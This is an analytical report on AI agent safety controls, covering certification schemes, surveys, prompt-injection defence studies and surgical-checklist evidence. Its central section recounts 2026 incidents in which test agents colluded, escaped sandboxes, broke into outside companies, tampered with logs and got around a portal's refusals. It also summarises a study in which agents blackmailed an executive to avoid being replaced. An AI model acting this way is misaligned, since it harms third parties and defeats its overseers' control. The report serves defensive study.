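The people who built the agent can assess it quickly because they know the system, but they also want to release it and tend to test for failures they have already thought of. Their confidence in a control is weak evidence that it works. In a survey by WanAware, a company that sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes.

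AIUC recommends three levels of internal review for high-risk systems. The agent's owner presents the evidence, a separate function challenges the tests and thresholds, and internal audit assesses whether the controls are well designed and working. AIUC also recommends outside reviewers when the organisation lacks the skill or independence to review the system itself, or when the agent has substantial authority. The company sells outside assessments, so it benefits from this advice, but the three-level structure is common in banks.

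A small retailer may not have an audit department, but someone in finance could do the job if they choose the sample themselves. If the customer service team picks 20 refunds for the auditor, it can pick ones the agent handled correctly. The auditor should also run at least one test in person, such as asking an employee, without warning, to stop the agent.

An audit can still produce weak evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* direct auditors to confirm that contracts contain audit requirements, that someone has reviewed policies in the past 12 months, and that a process exists for closing findings. These checks are worthwhile, but many concern documents and procedures. A retailer could satisfy them without anyone testing whether its agent can be made to pay the wrong card.

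### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the certificate applies to this management system. Certification does not cover whether a particular agent behaves safely.

The ISO 42001 certification audit has two stages, usually four to 12 weeks apart. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the first can identify areas of concern for the organisation to correct. In the second, auditors check whether the management system works effectively, including whether the organisation manages its AI risks in practice. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* sets requirements for certification bodies on matters such as audit time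 and withdrawing certificates.

So the audit checks more than whether policies exist. If the hypothetical retailer's policy requires a stop rehearsal every quarter, an auditor could ask for the records and check that staff fixed what went wrong. But the auditor is assessing the process and might not run a rehearsal, so the records might look in order even if the retailer had only ever stopped an idle agent.

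### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, is a certification scheme for agents that combines an audit with technical tests. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, says that it collects the audit evidence while AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate. The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios, and AIUC repeats them every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

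AIUC illustrates the scheme with an unauthorised refund. The evidence includes the settings that authorise each tool, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. An assessor then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its task. An unofficial copy of the requirement, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, lists this test as mandatory at least every three months. AIUC-1 therefore requires evidence at the "tested" grade for this control.

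Security executive Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and societal harm, so certification does not show that every control was tested. Zeltser also notes that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows to submit. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board includes testing kill switches by checking whether staff can pause or constrain an agent, but a buyer should check the audit report to see whether anyone did this.

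AIUC's independence is open to question. The company writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. According to Schellman, AIUC's team also helps clients close gaps before testing them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on insurance claims if it certified bad agents. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays itself.

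The two certificates cover different things, and Zeltser advises buyers to look for both. He also suggests asking which model versions and tools the audit covered and requesting the latest quarterly results. The date of those results matters because the hypothetical agent would handle about 108,000 tickets in the 90 days between tests, and a vendor could change the model on any of those days.

If the retailer bought its refund agent from a certified vendor, it would still have to test its own installation, because the vendor's certificate would not show whether the retailer's payment system checks the card or whether its night staff have permission to stop the agent. AIUC similarly argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether an organisation has adequate control over the agent built on it.

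## What AI companies' incidents in 2026 showed about these controls

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. The two companies' reports describe in detail how their controls failed, although most of the agents were still in training or evaluation, not working for customers.

Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The developer runs the model in a sandbox and switches off some of the safeguards in customers' versions so that the results reflect the model's full ability. Few other controls remain if the sandbox fails.

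### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to an evaluation called ExploitGym. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

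The first warnings came in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Heavy activity continued until the service went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders took the service offline after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

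OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began reaching the internet again through a different flaw in the same service. The incident response leaders had not yet understood that the agents were cooperating. A rule against restarting agents until the cause is clear might not have prevented the recurrence, because OpenAI had found and fixed a real cause.

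Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

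OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model family involved were shut down. They later found one more version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. Shutting down the whole family took nine days, probably because OpenAI's inventory of running models was incomplete.

### Anthropic's models in misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure led the company to search its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it tried to contact the three affected organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything.

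Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the environments were connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access but did not specify which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

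Anthropic later estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so people would have had time to intervene if a monitor had alerted them. But the company acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended.

The later assessment also disclosed a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent told to stop when uncertain, as the cyber agencies advise, also needs a working way to stop. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts of this incident, and staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

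Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about their beliefs. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Investigators should therefore be cautious about using an agent's written reasoning to establish why it acted, as IMDA also warns.

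### The Medicare portal and other cases

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on public medical spending got around restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

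Documents tabled in parliament in November show how slowly news of the breach travelled (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 35 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office was told nine days after the email arrived. That was 92 days after the breach: up to 54 days before OpenAI recognised it, at least 29 more before OpenAI reported it, and nine inside the government.

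Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly told the agent "no". A monitor that counted refusals might have alerted OpenAI or the government sooner. The government will also investigate why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In a similar case, Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a brief report on the Ukrainian-language site bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The incidents that Anthropic has since disclosed began earlier, in January, although the site describes the Gemini case as the first known of its kind.

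### How long each step took

The table covers the incidents with the clearest dates.

| Incident | First intrusion | Developer noticed | Developer stopped it | Affected party told | Intrusion to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 to 29 July | 20 July | 8 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | Halted all cyber evaluations on 23 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
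| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Run already over | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for between six and eight months. The company has since notified everyone affected.

A business would probably notice a fault sooner if it cost the business money. If the constructed refund agent paid a wrong refund on every ticket for eight days, the retailer would lose $384,000, and its finance staff would ask why. When an agent damages someone else's systems, its operator may see nothing unusual in its own accounts, so it has to look for the damage deliberately. The Medicare case came to light only because OpenAI looked for such damage.

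The operator also has to decide to tell the people affected. In November this was still entirely the companies' choice, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, although OpenAI and Anthropic had told Australia's parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report.

### Which checklist items failed

| Incident | Absent | Present but failed | Outside most deployment checklists |
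|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Separate credentials for each agent; a complete inventory of running models | Network isolation; the response to alerts | Checking that a test task has a legitimate solution |
| Anthropic | Live monitoring of these runs; clear limits on permitted targets | Coordination with the supplier; network isolation | Confirming before each run that the sandbox is sealed |
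| OpenAI and Medicare | The usual safeguards of public models | The portal's restrictions; timely detection | Knowing whom to notify outside the organisation, and by when |

In the OpenAI case, the company had given many agents the same credential for the package service, and they used it to create their message board without exploiting any flaw. Separate credentials would have made it easier to cut off or trace individual agents, but would not have closed the software flaws that let the agents reach the internet.

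On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material from the earlier activity in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping an agent therefore also has to cover any credentials it created or collected and any files it left where other agents can read them.

A deployment checklist is hard to apply to these cases mainly because the agents did their damage during training or testing. The prototype that caused most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never intended for release, so it would never have gone through a release checklist. The controls have to begin when a developer first connects a model to tools.

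Many of the items still apply at that point. An agent in a test needs an owner, its own identity, narrow permissions, a log it cannot alter and a way to stop every copy. The log needs particular protection because, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs while trying to make the evaluation accept false solutions.

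### What a checklist for testing should add

The first addition is a test of the sandbox. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the network settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The example retailer needs a simpler test. Before running its agent on 1,200 past tickets, the retailer should attempt one payment from the test environment and confirm that no money moves. If payments were enabled by mistake, even an agent that worked correctly would pay out about $24,000.

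Somebody should also check that the agent can complete the task by permitted means. In May, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open, and it tried to attack the package service to get them. Anthropic's evaluators now have to confirm that each challenge has a solution. The retailer's agent will always receive some refund tickets it cannot resolve, such as those with a missing order number, so it needs a permitted way to pass them to a person.

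The limits should cover targets and actions, and Anthropic advises writing them as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may confuse the model. Either wording is weaker than blocking the connection, but it takes little effort to include.

The final addition is a plan for telling outsiders. It should name the person who decides, set a deadline counted from when staff first suspect harm, and require confirmation that someone has read the notice. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government with the urgency a breach calls for. It emailed a general inbox almost a month after recording the incident. An operator may also have to warn people it has no contract with. The retailer could easily contact its own customers, but it would have to find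 the right person at another company whose website its agent had damaged.

Isolation checks would not have prevented every incident, because some tasks require the internet. The Medicare agent was researching public websites. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. For such tasks, the developer has to limit which sites the agent may use and what it may do there, and halt it when it tries to get around a refusal.

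### What the companies changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It also removed the package service from the test environment and began rebuilding the environment's isolation in several independent layers. OpenAI later said a significant number of workloads for cyber models and for Astra, its next major model, remained paused until it had moved them to stricter environments.

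The change most relevant to a checklist is in how OpenAI decides to stop an activity. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If staff cannot establish that a serious alert is false within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Together, these steps could take an hour. That would be slow for the refund agent, but it is much shorter than the roughly three days OpenAI's agents took to get from the internet into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation when nobody responds.

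Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause, whereas in June responders let the run continue after an alert. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both emphasise the missed warnings. Anthropic had a related problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives. Adding monitors does little good if people keep dismissing their alerts.

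Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own evaluations, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August it had resumed its cyber evaluations and most training, while some high-risk environments awaited manual review. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new rules.

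OpenAI was still making changes in the autumn. It postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Medicare breach became public, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian parliamentarians in October and described further internal measures.

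#### Results of the new controls

The companies have published some results, mostly from replaying the incidents or simulating similar ones. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that customers' versions use.

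A hundredfold reduction is large, but it may not be enough when many agents can share what they find. About 1,200 agents took part in the July activity. If all of them would otherwise have tried to break out, that reduction would still leave 12 trying, and any one that succeeded could tell the rest.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents, while the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main cases. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A control that relied on the newer models to avoid such actions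 would still fail often.

These replays use known attacks, so the companies could design their monitors with those attacks in mind. OpenAI's claim about the earlier warning also doesn't include a false alarm rate, so another organisation cannot tell how many staff it would need to handle the alerts.

#### Outside investigators

Both companies also brought in METR. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore excluded the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. Stopping the run then was probably the best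 chance to prevent the intrusion.

Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information, so it should be able to better investigate why the controls failed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full inquiry, including a check of whether the planned fixes address the causes, could take weeks or months.

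### What incident reports can show

One incident is enough to prove that a control can fail. Before July, OpenAI might reasonably have believed that its package service was a safe exception to the ban on internet access. The Hugging Face intrusion disproved that, and any organisation with a similar exception should test it.

Incident reports are much weaker evidence of how often a control works, because they have no comparison group, such as similar agents running for the same period without the control. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but the model could have reached the internet in all of those runs, so the figure does not show how often a properly sealed sandbox would contain the model.

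Companies usually do not report failures that another control contained. Anthropic did mention that its internal review found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Near misses like these could help show which backup controls worked, but companies have little reason to publish them, and outsiders cannot tell how many there were.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. A company that ran the same tests and never searched would appear to have had no incidents. If Australia adopts the reporting duty its government review recommended, the number of reported incidents may rise even if agents become safer, because companies will have to disclose cases they can now keep private.

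## Whether checklists reduce harm

A checklist can fail to prevent harm if organisations never install its controls, if the controls do not work, or if they work individually but leave gaps between them. Evidence on one of these points does not settle the others. Evidence that most companies have no kill switch, for example, would not establish how much harm one would prevent.

A direct test would compare incidents at organisations that applied a checklist with incidents at similar organisations that did not. Most published lists are based on security practice and expert judgement rather than such comparisons. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a minimum list for small and medium-sized companies that includes a register of agents, a business owner, a technical owner, a permission model, an audit trail and a kill switch. They acknowledge that their framework still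 needs to be validated through case studies, expert interviews or similar work. Such studies could show whether companies find the list usable, but they would be weak evidence that it reduces incidents.

### A survey that comes close to a direct comparison

Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling the exchange of sensitive data, surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals for its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026). Most worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. In the second quarter of 2026, they reported which of 11 controls their organisation had deployed and what incidents it had suffered in the previous 12 months. Among organisations with at most two of the controls, 91% reported an AI incident, compared with 34% of those with nine or more.

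Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The top group has only 32 organisations, but if the 34% covers all of them, 11 had an incident and the 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 52%, far below 91%.

But the survey mostly compares organisations' general data security. Kiteworks classes only three of the 11 controls as specific to AI: a kill switch, rules that keep sensitive data out of AI tools, and the forwarding of AI access logs to a central monitoring system. An organisation could reach the top group with just one of these. Respondents also described their current controls but the past year's incidents, so some organisations may have added controls because of an incident.

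Without asking a colleague, 49% of respondents could not identify their organisation's log management platform, which makes their answers about other controls less reliable. The report is also inconsistent. It attributes the 91% rate to a lack of controls, but elsewhere explains that organisations with few controls document fewer incidents because they cannot see them. It applies the 34% figure to the top group of 32 organisations in one passage and to the top two groups, with 136 organisations in total, in another.

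The survey is therefore evidence that companies with better general security report fewer AI incidents, but it cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of other differences between the companies.

### How many organisations have the controls

Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) claims that 60% of organisations cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Kiteworks surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025, and the table behind the claim lists a kill switch as "not in place" at 60% of organisations. Kiteworks inferred from this that those organisations could not stop an agent quickly. But a company with no formal kill switch might still stop an agent within minutes by ending its process and cancelling its credentials by hand. Having a kill switch also doesn't guarantee a quick stop, because a company might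 take an hour to decide to use it.

Some of the 60% may have had no agent to stop. Every organisation in the survey had agents on its roadmap, but only 33% had or planned agents that carry out whole workflows autonomously. Among organisations just starting to use AI, 79% had no kill switch.

In its 2026 survey, Kiteworks gives the share of organisations with a kill switch as 30% in some places and 21% in others. A note defines the 30% as those with a formal, documented capability to terminate agents, and says the survey measured automatic session termination separately. Kiteworks concludes that the gap has widened since 2025, but a difference between the two samples or sets of questions is a more likely explanation than companies dismantling their kill switches within months.

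23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could terminate an agent. For these organisations, a ticked "kill switch" box means at most that a kill switch has been configured.

Other surveys cover unknown agents and excessive access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises. Nearly two-thirds of enterprises reported an agent-related security incident in the past year, and 61% of those reporting incidents had data exposed, according to The Paypers. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) summarises surveys by 1Password and Okta.

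| Survey | Respondents | What the sponsor sells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders | Controls on data exchange | 60% have no kill switch |
| Kiteworks, 2026 | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | Controls on data exchange | 70% or 79% have no kill switch |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Security for software identities | 82% had unknown agents |
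| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies | Password and access management | 40% of developers give agents access that outlasts the task |
| Okta | 306 security executives | Identity management | 47% are confident they can identify every agent; 21% rely on shared or broadly privileged accounts |

Every sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey found. Kiteworks presents its own data as measured and the other two companies' data as self-reported, but its survey report describes all its findings as self-reported. The surveys all found that many organisations lack basic controls, which is probably true. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since one company's figures for organisations with a kill switch range from 21% to 40%.

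There is less data on rollback. A press release carried by AAP reports that only 30% of organisations have "robust, tested" ways to roll back harmful agent actions. This figure is more informative than a count of organisations with a backup because it takes testing into account, although respondents may differ on what counts as robust.

### What agent developers disclose

An organisation that buys an agent depends on the developer for much of the information it needs to complete its checklist. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety and evaluation, which made 240 entries across the 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of these.

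The 2025 AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four had a safety document specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers who publish safety tests more often test the underlying model, without the tools, memory and permissions that a deployment checklist covers.

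Stopping is better documented, with developers describing a way to pause or stop 20 agents. Four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the example retailer bought its refund agent on such a platform, it could not follow the advice to remove one tool or pause one agent unless its own payment and email systems could do it.

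A company may have a control that it has not publicly documented. Staufer and colleagues used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of 30 sent substantive comments. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm carried out penetration tests on its agents. That would satisfy a buyer's checklist that only asks whether testing took place, but HubSpot does not report how the firm tested the agents or what it found.

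Disclosure is also a poor guide to an agent's safety record. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. They include Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, and Manus, which had information in just one.

### How well single controls work in tests

Researchers can test one control at a time by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without that control. Several groups have tested defenses against prompt injection this way using AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains an attacker's instructions.

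Limiting what the agent may do has worked well in these tests. *Progent* (Shi, He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients for a payment. On AgentDojo, these rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 41% to about 2%. The constructed retailer's payment system similarly refuses a card that the token does not name.

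In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) split an agent's work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before the program can act on it. With this protection, the agent completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without it. A business would have to decide whether the added security justifies leaving more tasks for staff to finish.

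Giving an agent a way to refer problems to people can also help. *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (Gomez, 2025) tested this in a simulated office where an agent could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Across ten models, agents resorted to blackmail in 38.7% of runs. When they could report the conflict to a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. The experiment covers one invented scenario, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work.

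Defences with results like these can fail when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

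Those 12 defences mainly relied on instructions, extra training or filters that look for suspicious text. They did not include the two-model design or the limits on tool calls in *Progent*. Fixed rules should resist attacks better, except when the rules permit the malicious request.

Organisations also cannot estimate how well separate controls work together by multiplying their success rates. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed if they had refused them at their overall rate. They caught only six, probably because some commands were hard for both people and the automated check to recognise. Similarly, all ten controls on a checklist could miss the same attack.

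### What happened when hospitals adopted a checklist

Surgery has much better evidence on whole checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. They include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in time and counting the instruments.

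Two large studies of surgical safety checklists reached different results. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the hospitals adopted a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, adjusting for differences between patients.

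| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first study, but the changes in Ontario were small enough that they could be due to chance. The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, but the interval rules out an effect as large as the one in the first study.

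One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the list. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they completed it, and they reported doing so for nearly all operations. *The Checklist Conundrum* (Leape, 2014) argued that real use was probably much lower, and that teams need time, training and local adaptation before a checklist changes how they work. In the eight-hospital study, local leaders introduced the list and observers recorded what the teams did. Even with this support, only 57% of patients received all six of the safety measures that the observers tracked, up from 34% before.

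The hospitals also started from different levels of risk. Several of the eight were in poorer countries, where basic measures were less common, so there was more room for the list to improve care. Ontario's hospitals may already have been taking most of the steps on the list.

The first study could also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements during the same months would have counted as effects of the checklist. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

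A later trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) addressed part of this problem by introducing the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The trial is evidence that a well-introduced checklist can work, but results from two hospitals cannot show how often one would succeed elsewhere.

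#### How far the comparison with surgery holds

The Ontario experience applies most directly to an organisation that fills in its own checklist because someone requires it. Such an organisation can report almost perfect completion without changing how its staff or agents work.

Many items on an agent checklist differ from those in surgery because software enforces them. A surgical team has to remember the antibiotics for every patient, but once the retailer's payment system is set to reject unauthorised cards, it does so for every ticket, even if staff lose interest in the checklist. Items that depend on continuing human effort, such as approvals, rehearsals and log reviews, are more like the surgical ones.

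Unlike surgical teams, agents also face attackers. A fraudster will look for whatever the retailer's checklist leaves out, so an agent checklist that works this year may lose some of its effect as people learn to get around it.

Hospitals can also count outcomes more reliably than operators of AI agents can. A death soon after surgery almost always appears in the records, while an agent can leak a customer's address without anyone noticing. This makes an agent checklist harder to evaluate than a surgical one.

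### What insurance claims show in cyber security

Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the UK government launched in 2014, is closer to an agent checklist. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. The basic certificate relies on a self-assessment that an outside body reviews, while the "Plus" certificate adds technical tests.

In 2024, the UK government reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials controls made 92% fewer insurance claims than those without. Claims are a better measure than survey answers because companies file them to get money and insurers have a reason to check them. The scheme's controls also have to withstand real attackers.

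But 92% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of certification itself. Organisations choose to apply, and those that do may already take security more seriously. Their insurance may also differ, because smaller UK organisations that certify can receive some cyber insurance with the certificate, and a company that didn't choose its policy may be less likely to claim on it. A fair comparison would match organisations by size, industry, earlier claims and type of cover.

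Insurers and brokers have also studied single controls. Marsh McLennan's *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) matched customers' answers on security questionnaires with their later claims. Organisations that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unneeded functions, were about 5.6 times less likely to have a cyber incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were about 1.4 times less likely to have one, but only if they used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

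The same control looks far stronger when measured per account. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero, Bertoli and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts and estimated that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by more than 99%. Both estimates could be roughly right. An attacker who cannot get into one account can try another account or a software flaw, so protecting each account well may reduce a company's total incidents by much less.

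The same could happen with agents. Stopping 95% of prompt injections in a benchmark would not reduce an organisation's incidents by 95% if most of them came from faulty instructions, forgotten agents or stolen keys.

The updates and firewalls that Cyber Essentials requires address weaknesses that have been familiar for decades, and insurers have years of claims to learn from. An agent can cause a loss even when every conventional security control works, as the faulty refund agent did. The scheme's results are therefore encouraging for checklist items such as least privilege and secure configuration, but much less informative about approvals or rollback.

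### How a comparison can mislead

#### Careful organisations adopt more controls

Comparing incident totals can make a useless checklist look effective if careful organisations are more likely to adopt it. Suppose 100 careful organisations each have a 5% chance of an agent incident in a year, and 100 careless ones each have a 15% chance. If 80 of the careful organisations and 20 of the careless ones adopt a checklist that has no effect, the adopters can expect seven incidents (80 × 5% + 20 × 15%) and the other 100 organisations can expect 13 (20 × 5% + 80 × 15%). A researcher who compared only these totals would conclude that the checklist had cut incidents by almost half.

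This problem could explain part of the gap in Kiteworks' survey and part of the difference in Cyber Essentials claims. Adjusting for company size and industry helps, but researchers cannot easily measure how careful a company is.

#### People tick boxes without doing the work

If organisations report controls they do not have, comparing users with non-users will make a useful checklist look weak, because some of the supposed users do not use it. This may have happened in Ontario.

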